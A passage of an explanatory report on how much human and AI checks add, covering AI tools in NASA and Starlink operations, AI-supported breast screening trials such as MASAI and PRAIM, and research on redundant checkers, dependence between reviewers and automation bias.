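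People still make the decisions, but the tool influences what they know when they do. If a summary leaves out a fault, an official who relies on it could make an omission error without seeing any reason to question the summary. The risk is smaller if the official also gets the same information from ordinary engineering reviews. LeBlanc accepts that AI can mislead and says NASA has to test and measure new tools, but NASA does not appear to have published how often Holy Grail's summaries miss something important.

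NASA's inventory of AI uses, updated on 14 May 2026, lists more than 400. FedScoop reports that the overwhelming majority are pilot projects or at an even earlier stage. FedScoop also found no entry that mentions Holy Grail or Luna, the cloud platform on which the tool runs. NASA may have listed the tool under another description, but an outsider could not learn from the inventory that the tool had helped prepare a crewed launch.

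A flight controller in Mission Control relies on several specialists in a back room, each monitoring part of a larger system. In a more ambitious project, NASA and Microsoft are prototyping an AI agent that could fill one of those positions and would talk with the controller through a headset. NASA wants to find out early whether the agent helps controllers respond to unusual telemetry. NASA would also need to count the agent's missed faults and false alarms, because a faster response doesn't help if the agent's report is wrong.

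### Software that acts before anyone can check

Because of the signal delay, Perseverance's own software, ENav, steers between waypoints. *Learning to Drive on Mars* (2026) describes how ENav builds a map from pairs of camera images and chooses a safe path based on the ground's shape. ENav has driven most of the rover's journey. Shape alone doesn't show how much the wheels will slip, so smooth sand can look safer than it is. The drivers can compensate by placing waypoints away from sand, which is one reason their check of Claude's route mattered. To help Perseverance judge such ground itself, the paper presents a model trained on 45 km of the rover's driving and tested with a similar rover on Earth.

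Engineers also let a rover choose some of its own scientific targets. *AI actually flying on spacecraft today is a narrow fix* (Brown, 2026) reports that a Mars rover picks rocks to examine with a laser with 93% accuracy. A 7% error rate would be alarming for driving, but a badly chosen rock wastes only a measurement.

The number of decisions gives operators of large satellite constellations a different reason not to wait for a person. In a filing to the US Federal Communications Commission, SpaceX (2026) reported that its Starlink satellites made 207,152 collision-avoidance maneuvers from December 2025 through May 2026, an average of one every 76 seconds. First-generation satellites made 65,137 of them and second-generation satellites made 142,015. The total for the previous half-year was 148,696, according to *Every SpaceX Starlink satellite has to dodge a collision almost weekly*.

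The number of collision-avoidance maneuvers can rise without space becoming more dangerous. Discussing an earlier rise, de Selding pointed out in *Starlink performed 144,000 collision-avoidance maneuvers between December and May* that SpaceX had also lowered the level of risk at which its satellites move. They now maneuver when the estimated chance of a collision exceeds 3 in 10 million, whereas SpaceX gives the industry standard as 1 in 10,000.

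A large constellation needs a low threshold because small risks add up. If an operator ignored 200,000 encounters that each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of collision, it could expect 20 collisions. If each had a 3 in 10 million chance, it could expect 0.06. But a low threshold also leads to a huge number of unnecessary maneuvers, since at the threshold itself only about one in 3.3 million would prevent a collision. That ratio would be unacceptable in a screening programme, where each false alarm means further tests for a healthy woman. SpaceX says its extra maneuvers are a considerable burden, but a collision would destroy satellites and scatter debris.

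SpaceX describes a threshold for the calculated probability of a collision, along with rules about how closely two objects will pass. Nothing in that description requires machine learning. People choose the threshold and make agreements with other operators. For example, when another company's satellite passes through Starlink's orbits, the two operators often divide responsibility by time. The other operator is responsible for moving its satellite well in advance, and SpaceX takes over as the closest approach nears. If the other operator doesn't do enough, SpaceX can still move its own satellite.

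The system depends on other operators' predictions of where their satellites will be, and SpaceX reports serious problems with those predictions. Some operators publish none for long periods. Others publish paths that differ greatly from the real ones, or overstate how certain they are. If a prediction is wrong, the software could correctly calculate a low risk from it and leave the satellite on its course. Repeating the calculation would not help, just as new solutions with the same thruster file did not save Mars Climate Orbiter. SpaceX has an interest in making this complaint, because it wants the regulator to impose the same reporting duties on its competitors.

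### Does AI check the path of a crewed spacecraft?

There appears to be no public record of generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or code, checking the flight path of a crewed spacecraft. In TechTarget's *GenAI's role in a return trek to the moon and beyond*, Kevin Murphy, NASA's acting chief AI officer, says the Artemis programme uses generative AI to search technical documents, requirements, simulations and telemetry. NASA is also developing tools for risk management and engineering compliance. Murphy adds that in aviation, space and medicine "it is humans who have the final say". Public descriptions may be incomplete, since the inventory doesn't mention Holy Grail.

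News coverage of Artemis II can be misleading when it uses "AI" for any software that flies a spacecraft. Conventional navigation software applies equations that engineers wrote, such as those that fit an orbit to tracking data, while machine-learning software gets its behaviour from training on examples. A spacecraft can steer itself without machine learning. Engineers can check a conventional calculation line by line or repeat it in a second program, as MESSENGER's two teams did, but they can't trace a language model's answer in the same way.

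Even conventional software rarely navigates a deep-space mission alone. According to NASA's *Report of the Autonomous Navigation Demonstration Relevance Assessment Team* (2024), no spacecraft had yet navigated itself through several phases of a mission. Spacecraft that had navigated themselves in deep space relied on camera images, without the radio measurements that ground teams use. The assessment team recommended a trial flight from low Earth orbit to the Moon, with limited autonomy, to find out when ground operators need to intervene.

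### Are operators too cautious?

In *AI is ready to run spacecraft*, Martin Halliwell (2026) argues that constellations are becoming too large for people to manage and that AI will soon be able to help, if the industry allows it. NASA's 2024 navigation team expected onboard navigation to reduce operators' repetitive work and the demand for time on the Deep Space Network's antennas.

Tremper (2026), by contrast, argues in *AI is not ready to fly solo in space* that AI is not yet intelligent enough to deal with the unknown and keep travellers safe. Science News' *Space tech* favours leaving the heavy computation to algorithms and the final decisions to human experts. A writer in The Space Review worries about what happens to exploration when people leave it to machines, a concern that lower error rates would not resolve.

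Halliwell and Tremper are partly talking about different jobs. A constellation operator handles the same kind of event thousands of times, so it can measure how often the software is wrong, and it can usually replace a lost satellite. A crew may face a situation nobody has met before and have no way to replace what is lost. Starlink's record supports Halliwell on routine avoidance, but a fixed threshold is much easier to trust than a language model's plan. For plans, the failures in the trajectory studies support Tremper's caution, at least until researchers repeat the harder tests with current models.

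Rover routes fall between these cases, and JPL could collect the missing evidence. If its drivers reviewed 300 AI-drafted routes and found no dangerous errors, they could be fairly confident that fewer than 1% of such routes contain one. That rate might still be too high for a rover that NASA can't replace. The drivers would have to keep reviewing every route and recording every change, even after a long run of routes that needed no changes.

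## Where is AI accepted in reading medical images?

Radiologists can choose from far more AI products than spacecraft engineers can. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether companies may sell a medical device in the US, keeps a public list of devices that use AI. The list had 1,614 entries after an update on 4 September 2026, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026), a guide by a consultancy for drug and device companies. The FDA authorised 181 of these devices in the first half of 2026, 135 of which came under its radiology panel.

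The proportion was similar over the whole period to the end of 2025, with radiology accounting for 1,094 of 1,430 entries, or 76.5%. Pouyan Golshani, the radiologist who led that count, points out in GigHz's *Three in Four FDA Authorizations of AI Medical Devices Were in Radiology* (2026) that radiology already had digital images, common file standards and systems for sending scans to their readers. His study didn't test whether this explains the concentration. *Clinical Specialty Expansion of AI-Enabled and Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee and Youn, 2026) found that radiology's share peaked at 85.5% in 2020–22 and fell to 77.5% over the next three years.

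The FDA's list is an imperfect count of products. The agency compiles it partly by looking for AI terms in public summaries, so it misses some devices. It can also list a device twice if the maker obtains a new authorisation for an updated version.

The list is an even poorer guide to use, because an authorisation lets a company sell a device but doesn't mean that hospitals buy it or radiologists keep using it. Payment gives a rough indication of use. By mid-2024, the agency that runs Medicare and Medicaid, the main US public health insurance programmes, had assigned payment for only around ten of the about 900 devices then listed, according to a trade report cited by IntuitionLabs. Hospitals can also pay for software from their own budgets, so many more than ten may have been in use.

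An authorisation is also weak evidence that patients benefit. About 96% of the devices came through the FDA's 510(k) process, in which a company shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. TechTarget's *Less than 1% of FDA-cleared AI devices tested for clinical benefits* reports that researchers looked for trials of 1,357 listed devices and could link only 34 to a registered prospective trial, which enrols patients and then follows them. Researchers had evaluated just three devices for outcomes such as death, illness or readmission to hospital.

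### What the software does

One common use of AI is deciding which scans are urgent. MedTech Dive, a trade news site that tracks the FDA's list, mentions software that sorts CT scans by signs of serious conditions. If the software misses an emergency, the scan keeps its normal place in the queue and a radiologist still reads it, but perhaps too late. A false alarm makes other patients wait longer. Lee and Youn note that emergency physicians or neurologists may act on the output of these tools, so the radiologist may not be the first to respond.

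The first radiology device on the FDA's list, ImageChecker, dates from 1998 and marked suspicious areas on mammograms. *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations from the European Society of Breast Imaging, describes a laboratory test in which radiologists using a modern system improved their sensitivity from 83% to 86% and their specificity from 77% to 79%, while spending about as long on each case. The recommendations also cite a review of sixteen studies in which AI working alone beat radiologists in laboratory tests but only matched the readings that radiologists had made in real screening, which is the more relevant comparison for practice.

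Measurement software outlines an organ, a blood vessel or a tumour and calculates its size. A radiologist can check the outline fairly easily by seeing whether it follows the edge of the structure. A risk score is harder to check because it has no visible counterpart in the image. Software that speeds up imaging, another use on MedTech Dive's list, may be harder still to check. If it blurs out a small detail, the radiologist may have no other picture to compare with.

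Drafting reports is a newer use of AI, and the FDA's list has little information about it. IntuitionLabs cites two reviews of the list, from October 2023 and December 2024, that found no devices based on large language models. The FDA has since published a discussion paper on how to assess medical devices that use generative AI, with comments due by 19 October 2026. The list also excludes software that isn't regulated as a device, so hospitals may use drafting tools that don't appear on it. To check a draft, a radiologist has to compare each sentence with the image and look for findings the draft omits.

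In breast screening, AI can help decide how many people read an image. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, finds the strongest evidence of benefit in breast screening and colonoscopy, because researchers have run randomised trials of AI in both.

### The MASAI trial

MASAI, the Swedish trial of AI in breast screening, enrolled 105,934 women at four screening sites between April 2021 and December 2022. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports what screening found in the whole group. After a radiographer had taken the images, the hospital's image system randomly assigned each examination to AI-supported reading or ordinary double reading. The women and the radiographers didn't know which group an examination was in, but the radiologists did. Before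 a session, each radiologist rolled a die instead of choosing which group's images to read, so the same 16 radiologists covered both groups.

In the control group, two radiologists read every examination, and the second could see the first one's verdict. In the AI group, only the highest-scoring tenth of examinations went to two radiologists. The software marked suspicious areas only in examinations scoring 8 to 10, and scored each mark from 1 to 98. Lång and colleagues explain that the trial withheld marks from the other 70% of examinations because extra marks might distract readers or cause false alarms. The software failed to process 342 examinations, which went to ordinary reading but still counted in the AI group's results. A clinic relying on this kind of triage would need enough radiologists to cover such failures.

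The table combines results from Hernström and colleagues with interval cancer rates from Gommers and colleagues (2026). False positives are recalls minus cancers detected at screening.

| | AI-supported reading | Double reading without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Screen readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
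| False positives | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

Radiologists in the AI group made 44.2% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers per thousand women, with a plausible range of 9% to 51%. They recalled 83 more women than the control group, and cancers accounted for 76 of those additional recalls. The false-positive rate was about 1.5% in both groups, so the extra cancers were not explained by a general tendency to recall more women.

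The earlier safety analysis of 80,033 women had been less conclusive. Screening found 6.1 cancers per thousand women with AI and 5.1 without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The trial's safety requirement was only that the AI group exceed three per thousand, which was easy to meet because ordinary reading already found about five.

The number of readings fell by 44.2%, but working time may have fallen by less. If each reading took 72 seconds with AI and 63 without, as in the earlier timing study cited by Al-Bazzaz and colleagues, radiologists would save about 36% of their reading time. Jessie Gommers, who led the 2026 analysis, said in a Lancet news release quoted by AJMC (2026) that the saving could free radiologists for other clinical work and might shorten patients' waits.

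Screening can also find cancers that would never have harmed the woman, which doctors call overdiagnosis. Screening found 270 invasive cancers in the AI group and 217 in the control group, and most of the extra ones were small and had not spread to the lymph nodes. It also found 68 in situ cancers in the AI group and 45 in the control group. In situ cancers are still confined to where they began. About half of the extra ones were of the highest grade, and the number of lowest-grade ones, which are the most likely to be harmless, did not increase. This makes widespread overdiagnosis less likely but can't rule it out, because nobody knows how an individual tumour would have developed without treatment.

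### Interval cancers and the extra detections

MASAI's main outcome was the rate of interval cancers. The researchers decided beforehand that AI-supported reading would be acceptable if its rate was at most 20% higher than that of double reading. The observed rate was 12% lower, with a plausible range from 35% lower to 18% higher. The whole range was below the limit, so the trial met its goal.

The trial did not show that AI reduces interval cancers. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, describes the 12% reduction as nonsignificant. Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women shows that AI improves breast cancer screening* (2026) less accurately presents it as a reduction that AI achieved. The AI group also had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 against 89) and fewer large or more advanced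 ones (38 against 48), but Gommers and colleagues report these comparisons only descriptively.

The published rates correspond to about 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the control group, a difference of 11. If all 76 extra cancers found at screening would otherwise have come to light before the next screening, the difference should have been much closer to 76. Even the most favourable plausible estimate is only about 33 fewer interval cancers. Chance may explain part of this shortfall, since the true gain in detection could be as small as 9%, or about 24 cancers. The rest probably arose because many of the extra cancers would have been found at a later screening or would never have caused trouble.

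The trial's sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers, or 338 out of about 420 in the AI group. Finding more slow-growing cancers therefore raises sensitivity even if it prevents no interval cancers. Results from the women's next screening round would help show whether AI mostly found cancers early or the extra cancers were mostly overdiagnosed, because only early detection should lead to radiologists finding fewer cancers in the AI group next time.

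### PRAIM and other screening studies

The German PRAIM study covered 463,094 women, more than four times as many as MASAI, in a programme where two radiologists read each mammogram independently. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, the 2025 report of the study, describes radiologists who interpret hundreds of images a week, most with no sign of cancer. According to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, a review that summarises the results, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per thousand women when they used AI and 5.7 when they did not. With AI, they recalled slightly fewer women, 37.4 per thousand against 38.3, and a larger share of biopsies found cancer, 64.5% against 59.2%.

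These results resemble MASAI's, but PRAIM did not assign examinations at random. Radiologists chose whether to use the AI, and their choices could produce a difference in detection rates even if the software had no effect. For example, suppose radiologists find 620 cancers among 100,000 women and use AI for half of the examinations. If they use it slightly more often for images that already look worrying, 335 of the cancers might fall in the AI half and 285 in the other. The rates would then be 6.7 and 5.7 per thousand, as in PRAIM. The same could happen if the best radiologists used the software more often than others did.

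Researchers can adjust for recorded differences, such as a woman's age or which radiologist read the image, but a radiologist's first impression of an image is much harder to adjust for because nobody writes it down. Randomisation avoids the problem because the assignment doesn't depend on the image or the radiologist. PRAIM is still useful evidence that radiologists can work with AI in an ordinary national programme without recalling more women, and its agreement with MASAI makes a large bias less likely.

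Denmark's programme reported a similar improvement with AI, again without randomisation. According to the same review, detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 cancers per thousand, while false positives fell from 2.39% to 1.63% and the reading workload fell by a third. In MASAI, by contrast, false positives stayed level. Programmes set their own thresholds for recall, so one may use AI mainly to find more cancers and another to recall fewer healthy women.

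In ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish study led by Karin Dembrower, the radiologists couldn't see the AI's results when they made their own readings. AuntMinnie reports that replacing one of the two radiologists with AI reduced false positives overall. Lehnen and colleagues cite the study's finding that two radiologists plus AI performed better than two radiologists alone.

Another randomised trial, ScreenTrustMRI, uses AI after radiologists have read the mammograms. *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening* describes how the software scores the mammograms they passed as normal. The trial invites women with the top 6.9% of scores to take part and randomly assigns participants to an extra MRI scan or no scan. The AI can't cancel a recall in this design, so a wrong high score leads at most to an unneeded scan and the tests that may follow it.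 The trial mainly tests whether fewer women in the MRI group have an advanced cancer within 27 months. Its first report covers only the cancers that MRI detected, so it can't answer that question.

### How did the readers handle the AI's mistakes?

MASAI compared two complete ways of working. The AI group had a sorted worklist, visible scores, marks on the images and an instruction to recall nearly all of the highest-scoring 1%. A health service that copied all of these could reasonably expect a similar result in similar conditions. The trial didn't test the parts separately, so it would be a less reliable guide for a service that bought the same software but left out the marks or the instruction.

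The totals suggest that the radiologists often disagreed with the software. The software assigned each score to roughly a tenth of examinations, so about 5,300 in the AI group would have had the top score of 10. The radiologists recalled only 1,110 women in that group. Even if all of those women had a score of 10, the radiologists must have passed nearly four in five of the highest-scoring examinations, so they clearly did not recall women automatically because of a high score.

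We can't tell from the totals how often radiologists were right to disagree with the AI. In earlier studies that Lång and colleagues cite, 45% of interval cancers followed examinations that AI scored 10. If the same was true of the control group's 93 interval cancers, about 42 women would have had such an examination. If AI support had led radiologists to recall all of them and had changed nothing else, interval cancers would have fallen from 93 to about 51, but the AI group had about 82.

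One possible reason is that radiologists looked at the marked areas and dismissed them. Another is that the signs were too faint to justify a recall, since experts reviewing old mammograms find highly suspicious signs in only 20–30% of interval cancers. A third is that the AI helped with some high-scoring examinations, while having only one reader led to more misses among the low-scoring ones. Researchers could investigate these explanations by listing every interval cancer with its score, its marks and each reader's decision. Experiments that deliberately show clinicians wrong AI readings test their behaviour more directly.

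### Would one radiologist with AI do as well?

All the MASAI readings took place at a single unit in Malmö, using one AI product and one manufacturer's mammography machines, and 14 of the 16 radiologists had more than five years' experience. Screening in the control group found 73.8% of cancers, close to the roughly 70–72% that Lehnen and colleagues report for German screening in 2011–2016, so the trial's baseline was not unusually poor. But the Swedish radiologists recalled only about 2% of women, compared with nearly 4% in PRAIM, and AI might have a different effect on readers who already recall many more.

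The results are hardest to apply in countries such as the United States, where usually only one radiologist reads each mammogram. MASAI saved work by removing the second reading from most examinations, which isn't possible where there is only one reading. Adding AI there could even take more time, since the radiologist would have to consider its scores and marks as well as the image.

In MASAI, about 90% of the examinations in the AI group had only one reader, but probably few of the cancers were in that 90%. If 87–90% of the cancers found at screening came from examinations with a score of 10, as in the earlier studies, two people read the images of about 300 of the 338 women whose cancers were found. The trial therefore gives good evidence that one reader can handle examinations the software rates as low-risk. It gives much less evidence about a lone radiologist deciding whether to believe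 a high score, the decision that matters most where nobody else will read the image. To test that, a trial would have to randomly assign examinations to one radiologist with AI or one without.

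## How much does a second or third checker add?

Double reading of mammograms and the two-team checks on MESSENGER's maneuvers both rely on a second checker to catch what the first one missed. The usual argument for such checks is based on multiplying the miss rates. If the checks are independent and each checker misses 10% of faults, two checkers miss 10% of 10%, or 1%, and three miss 0.1%.

Even under these assumptions, each extra checker adds much less than the one before. Out of 1,000 faults, the first checker catches 900, the second another 90 and the third another 9, although all three do the same amount of work. The assumptions are also optimistic. Cymek (2024), in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, makes a similar calculation but warns that people who repeat each other's work are rarely completely independent.

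### When one miss makes another more likely

The *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications* (Swain and Guttmann, 1980) gave nuclear engineers a way to account for dependence between tasks. An analyst chooses one of five levels of dependence by judging how closely two tasks are related in function, place and time. Each level has a formula for the chance that a person fails at the second task after a failure at the first.

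In the table, N is the second checker's usual miss rate, and each checker misses 10% of faults. The last column assumes the third checker depends on the second the way the second depends on the first.

| Dependence | Miss rate after a first miss | At N = 10% | Both miss | All three miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | N | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Low | (1 + 19N)/20 | 14.5% | 1.45% | 0.21% |
| Moderate | (1 + 6N)/7 | 22.9% | 2.3% | 0.52% |
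| High | (1 + N)/2 | 55% | 5.5% | 3.0% |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 10% | 10% |

*Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* (Yang and Park, 2026) shows that all five formulas have the same form. In effect, the second checker automatically repeats a fixed share of the first checker's misses and checks the rest as well as usual. The share is 5% for low dependence, about 14% for moderate and 50% for high.

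That share limits how much a more skilled second checker can help. With high dependence, both checkers would still miss 5% of faults even if N fell to zero, barely less than 5.5%. Reducing the dependence from high to moderate would cut the 5.5% to 2.3% with no improvement in skill. Two moderately dependent checkers also miss fewer faults than three highly dependent ones.

The percentages have little evidence behind them. Yang and Park report that the handbook gave no documented basis for them and recommended revising them as data became available, yet analysts have used them unchanged for over four decades. Yang and Park estimated dependence from records of students starting up a simulated reactor. Their results for eight pairs of actions ranged from 20% to 100%, but each result rests on only one or two students who failed both actions. The experiment also measured dependence between one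 operator's successive actions, which may be higher or lower than dependence between two people. The table is therefore useful for seeing how much dependence matters, but unreliable for estimating how dependent any particular pair of checkers is.

Two checkers can miss the same faults even if they never communicate, because some faults are harder to see than others. Suppose that 800 of 1,000 faults are easy and each checker misses 2.5% of them, while the other 200 are hard and each checker misses 40%. Each checker then misses 100 faults in total. Two checkers would both miss about 32 faults, compared with 10 if every fault were equally hard. Three checkers would all miss about 13, compared with one. Nearly all of these shared misses are hard faults, so keeping the checkers apart would not prevent them.

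### Rules for combining checkers

The rule for settling disagreements between checkers can matter as much as the number of checkers. The next table assumes three independent checkers who each miss 10% of faults and raise false alarms on 5% of sound cases. The last two columns apply these rates to 10,000 cases that include 60 faults, the same prevalence as in the earlier screening illustration.

| Rule | Faults missed | False alarms | Missed out of 60 faults | False alarms in 9,940 sound cases |
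|---|---|---|---|---|
| One checker alone | 10% | 5% | 6 | 497 |
| Any one of three may object | 0.1% | 14.3% | 0.06 | 1,418 |
| Two of three must object | 2.8% | 0.7% | 1.7 | 72 |
| All three must object | 27.1% | 0.01% | 16 | 1 |

If one checker's objection is enough to raise an alarm, the checkers catch between one and two more faults than under the two-of-three rule, but they also raise about 1,350 more false alarms. A spacecraft team might accept that to protect a mission, but a screening programme could hardly recall so many healthy women.

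The two-of-three rule results in fewer missed faults and fewer false alarms than a single checker. It can avoid the usual tradeoff between the two because two independent checkers seldom make the same mistake. The advantage shrinks if the checkers tend to be wrong about the same cases.

Arbitration by a third reader gives the same verdicts as the two-of-three rule if that reader is as accurate and independent as the other two. It takes less work because the third reader sees only the cases on which the first two disagree, about 955 out of 10,000 in this example.

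A fault that the first two readers both miss never reaches the arbitrator. In the example, 1% of faults get past both readers and the arbitrator wrongly clears another 1.8%, for a total of 2.8% missed. If the first two readers were highly dependent, 5.5% of faults would get past both, however good the arbitrator was. Real arbitrators may also make more mistakes than the example assumes, because the cases that divide two readers are often hard.

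### Double reading of mammograms

*Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* reports on 99,013 screening examinations in which a second radiologist read each examination without knowing the first one's verdict. The first radiologist recalled 2,928 women, of whom 616 had cancer. The second recalled another 612, of whom 82 had cancer.

The second reading raised detection from 6.2 to 7.0 cancers per thousand examinations, an increase of 13%, and false positives from 23.4 to 28.7 per thousand. About 21% of the first radiologist's recalls were cancers, compared with 13% of those the second radiologist added. For each extra cancer found, the programme needed about 1,200 second readings and recalled six or seven more women without cancer.

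The comparison may not show how well a radiologist would do alone, because working in a programme with two readers may have made the first reader search more or less carefully. A trial that randomly assigned examinations to one reader or two would measure the difference better.

The figures also suggest that a third radiologist would find few of the remaining cancers. If the two readers were equally good and independent, finding 82 cancers on top of 616 would imply that each missed about 13% and that together they missed only about 13 cancers. Screening programmes miss far more. Double reading in MASAI's control group found 73.8% of cancers, and at that rate this programme would have had nearly 250 interval cancers. Many interval cancers are invisible or barely visible on the earlier mammogram, so another person looking at the same image is unlikely to help.

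Other studies disagree about the size of the benefit. According to Cymek's review, some found that two readers detected slightly more cancers than one, while another found no difference. In a further study, the extra false alarms outweighed the extra cancers detected. A comparison of blinded and open double reading found that blinded reading detected slightly more cancers but raised slightly more false alarms.

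Arbitration can remove many of the false alarms. Frost, Dalgleish and colleagues (2022), in *Meeting Abstracts from the British Society of Breast Radiology Annual Scientific Meeting*, audited the weekly meeting at a breast unit in Bath, where radiologists discuss everyone whom either reader wants to recall. Over 18 months, the radiologists discussed 395 patients and recalled 212, of whom 51 had cancer. The meeting nearly halved the number of recalls, but the audit gives no count of cancers later found among the other 183 patients, so we can't tell how many of the decisions not to recall were mistakes. The unit also treats women with symptoms, so its cancer rate is much higher than in routine screening.

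A screening unit in Gateshead used a third reader when only one of two readers wanted to recall a woman. After the national target for recalls fell, the unit also began using a third reader when both wanted to recall her (Morrell, Lowes and colleagues, 2024). A third reader who can only cancel recalls can't find a cancer that the other two missed, and may dismiss one that they both saw.

### Double-checking medicines

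Many hospitals require two nurses to check certain high-risk medicines before giving them to a patient. In an independent check, each nurse works out the dose separately. In a "primed" check, the second nurse already knows the first nurse's answer and only has to agree with it. *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a systematic review, points out that a record of a completed double check may refer to either kind.

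*Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* cites an older comparison that found 2.98 errors per thousand medicines with one nurse checking and 2.12 with two, a reduction of 29%. The researchers who made the comparison doubted that such a small effect mattered clinically. A second nurse who independently caught 90% of the errors the first missed would have reduced the rate to about 0.3.

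Later research has not settled the question. *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* cites a systematic review that found insufficient evidence that double-checking reduces errors. Most of the studies it covered did not define an independent check or did not measure whether nurses carried one out. *Assessing the Effectiveness of Interventions Implemented by Nurses* cites what appears to be the same review as showing that double-checking is not effective as nurses practise it. This claim goes further than the evidence, because a study can't show that independent checks fail without measuring whether nurses performed them.

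Staff often skip most of the steps in a double check. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a simulation exercise on giving opioid painkillers safely, participants carried out a median of one of the seven steps. The most common was checking the dose, which 48% did. The poor results of double-checking on real wards may be partly due to checks that staff recorded but never completed.

Some evidence favours the second check. The study of antimicrobial doses linked double-checking to a 30% lower risk of omitted doses. A hospital audit, *Associations of person-related, environment-related and communication-related factors on medication errors*, found that errors were less likely to be harmful where staff had double-checked the medicine. Neither result proves that the second check was responsible, since wards that check twice may differ in other ways.

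A hospital in Victoria, Australia, tried removing the second nurse from checks on some high-risk medicines. *Medication safety in acute care in Australia* reports that staff recorded four errors over seven months, compared with five in the same months of the previous year. With so few errors, the study could have missed even a large change in risk, and staff may not have reported every error.

### Why people relax when someone else also checks

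People sometimes put less effort into a task when they share it with others, which psychologists call social loafing. In early experiments, people clapped more quietly and pulled less hard on a rope in a group than alone. Cymek explains that the effect is stronger when nobody can tell who contributed what, when a partner performs well and when two people do exactly the same work. A checker in that position may reasonably expect to find little by trying harder, and may expect nobody to notice if they don't.

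Two people may also fail together because they rely on the same automated aid. That may have happened in the follow-up experiment in Skitka's NASA report, where a second crew member reduced neither omission nor commission errors. *Automation bias and errors* (Skitka and colleagues, 2000) appears to describe the same experiment, which compared 48 pairs of students with 48 students working alone. One member of each pair flew the simulated aircraft and made all the responses, and the other helped watch the instruments while solving multiplication problems.

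Participants missed an average of 1.85 of the six events that the aid failed to announce, or 31%. If both members of a pair had independently missed 31%, the pair would have missed only about 10%. The experiment did not establish why the second person failed to help. The multiplication problems may have taken up too much attention, or each student may have relied on the other or on the aid.

Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), in *Lean back or lean in?*, tested whether people also relax after a machine has checked. They asked 42 students to search 320 images of circuit boards for defects. Half worked alone, and the others received boards that had already been marked, supposedly by a robot but in fact by the researchers. The robot appeared to find all 72 defects in the first three-quarters of the task, but it missed five in the last quarter.

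Students working alone found an average of 4.23 of those five defects, while students working after the robot found 3.30, so they missed about 15% and 34% respectively. Both groups searched for the same five defects, so the difference was not due to the robot missing harder ones. In the handbook's terms, students who worked after the robot automatically repeated about 22% of its misses, which puts them between moderate and high dependence.

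The two groups spent about the same time on each board and inspected about the same area. Cymek and colleagues suggest that the students who followed the robot looked at the defects but paid too little attention to notice them. A supervisor who measured only how long people spent checking would have missed the problem. The experiment was small, and the students had no experience inspecting circuit boards. They had also just seen the robot find 72 defects in a row, so they had good reason to expect an unmarked board to be sound.

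People don't always put in less effort when someone else is also checking. In Cymek's 2024 experiments, people searched for the letter E in blurred images that imitated mammograms. In the blinded version, people working alone found 39.8% of the targets, while pairs found 70.9%. Two people working independently at the solo rate would have found about 64%, so the pairs did at least that well. The pairs also raised more false alarms, an average of 3.0 over 320 images, compared with 1.6 for people working alone.

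In the other version, the second inspector could see marks that supposedly came from a very reliable first inspector. Second inspectors spent 7.0 seconds on each image, compared with 8.9 seconds for first inspectors and 7.6 for people working alone. They raised very few false alarms. When the marks stopped in the last quarter of the task, second inspectors found 3.05 of nine targets, about the same as the 3.21 found by people working alone. Pairs still found about 67% of the targets in that quarter.

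Cymek describes an earlier pair of experiments that found a larger effect than the letter search did. People checked the quality of chemicals while handling two other tasks. If they could see the ratings of a highly reliable first checker, they checked much less and missed more defects, but if they couldn't see the ratings, they kept up their effort. Cymek suggests that the heavier workload may explain the larger effect. Radiologists and nurses often face interruptions and other duties, so they may behave more like the people checking chemicals.

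### How to make checks more independent

The simplest measure is to hide the first checker's verdict until the second has recorded their own. The second checker then can't copy the answer or search only the areas the first one marked. But two people who search separately often disagree, and someone has to settle the disputes. Hiding the verdict also doesn't help with faults that are equally hard for both people to see.

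A checker who uses different data can catch faults that checkers sharing the same data miss. A second radiologist may see no more in a mammogram than the first, but an MRI scan can show a tumour that the mammogram doesn't. Mars Climate Orbiter's onboard figures could have provided a similar check on its trajectory. An organisation can find which checks share data by listing each checker's inputs.

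Using different software protects against mistakes in one program but not against errors in shared inputs or assumptions, as with MESSENGER's two teams. Two AI models trained on similar data may also fail on similar cases, so an organisation would need to measure how often both are wrong on the same case before treating them as two checks.

Separate accountability means someone can later find out what each checker saw and decided, which removes one of the conditions that encourage social loafing. In an experiment with airline pilots, Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that telling pilots they would be accountable had no significant effect on their performance. But pilots who said they felt accountable were more likely to verify the automation and made fewer errors. They may already have been more careful people, so the result doesn't show that a manager can produce the same behaviour by assigning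 responsibility.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's newer method for analysing dependence also starts with what two tasks have in common. An analyst identifies how two possible failures are related, then works out how the first would change the conditions for the second. For example, if the first checker approves a plan an hour late, the second may have to rush. An analyst who considered only whether the two people worked separately would miss that link.

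### When staff are scarce

A second check takes time from people who have other work to do. In the blinded study, it took roughly 1,200 second readings to find one more cancer. Each reading without AI took 63 seconds in the study that Al-Bazzaz and colleagues cite, so 1,200 would take 21 hours, not counting further tests for women whom the second reader recalls. A programme with too few radiologists might save more lives by using those hours to shorten the wait for patients with symptoms. Nurses face a similar problem, and the review of their double checks lists heavy workloads, interruptions and the lack of a second nurse among the main obstacles.

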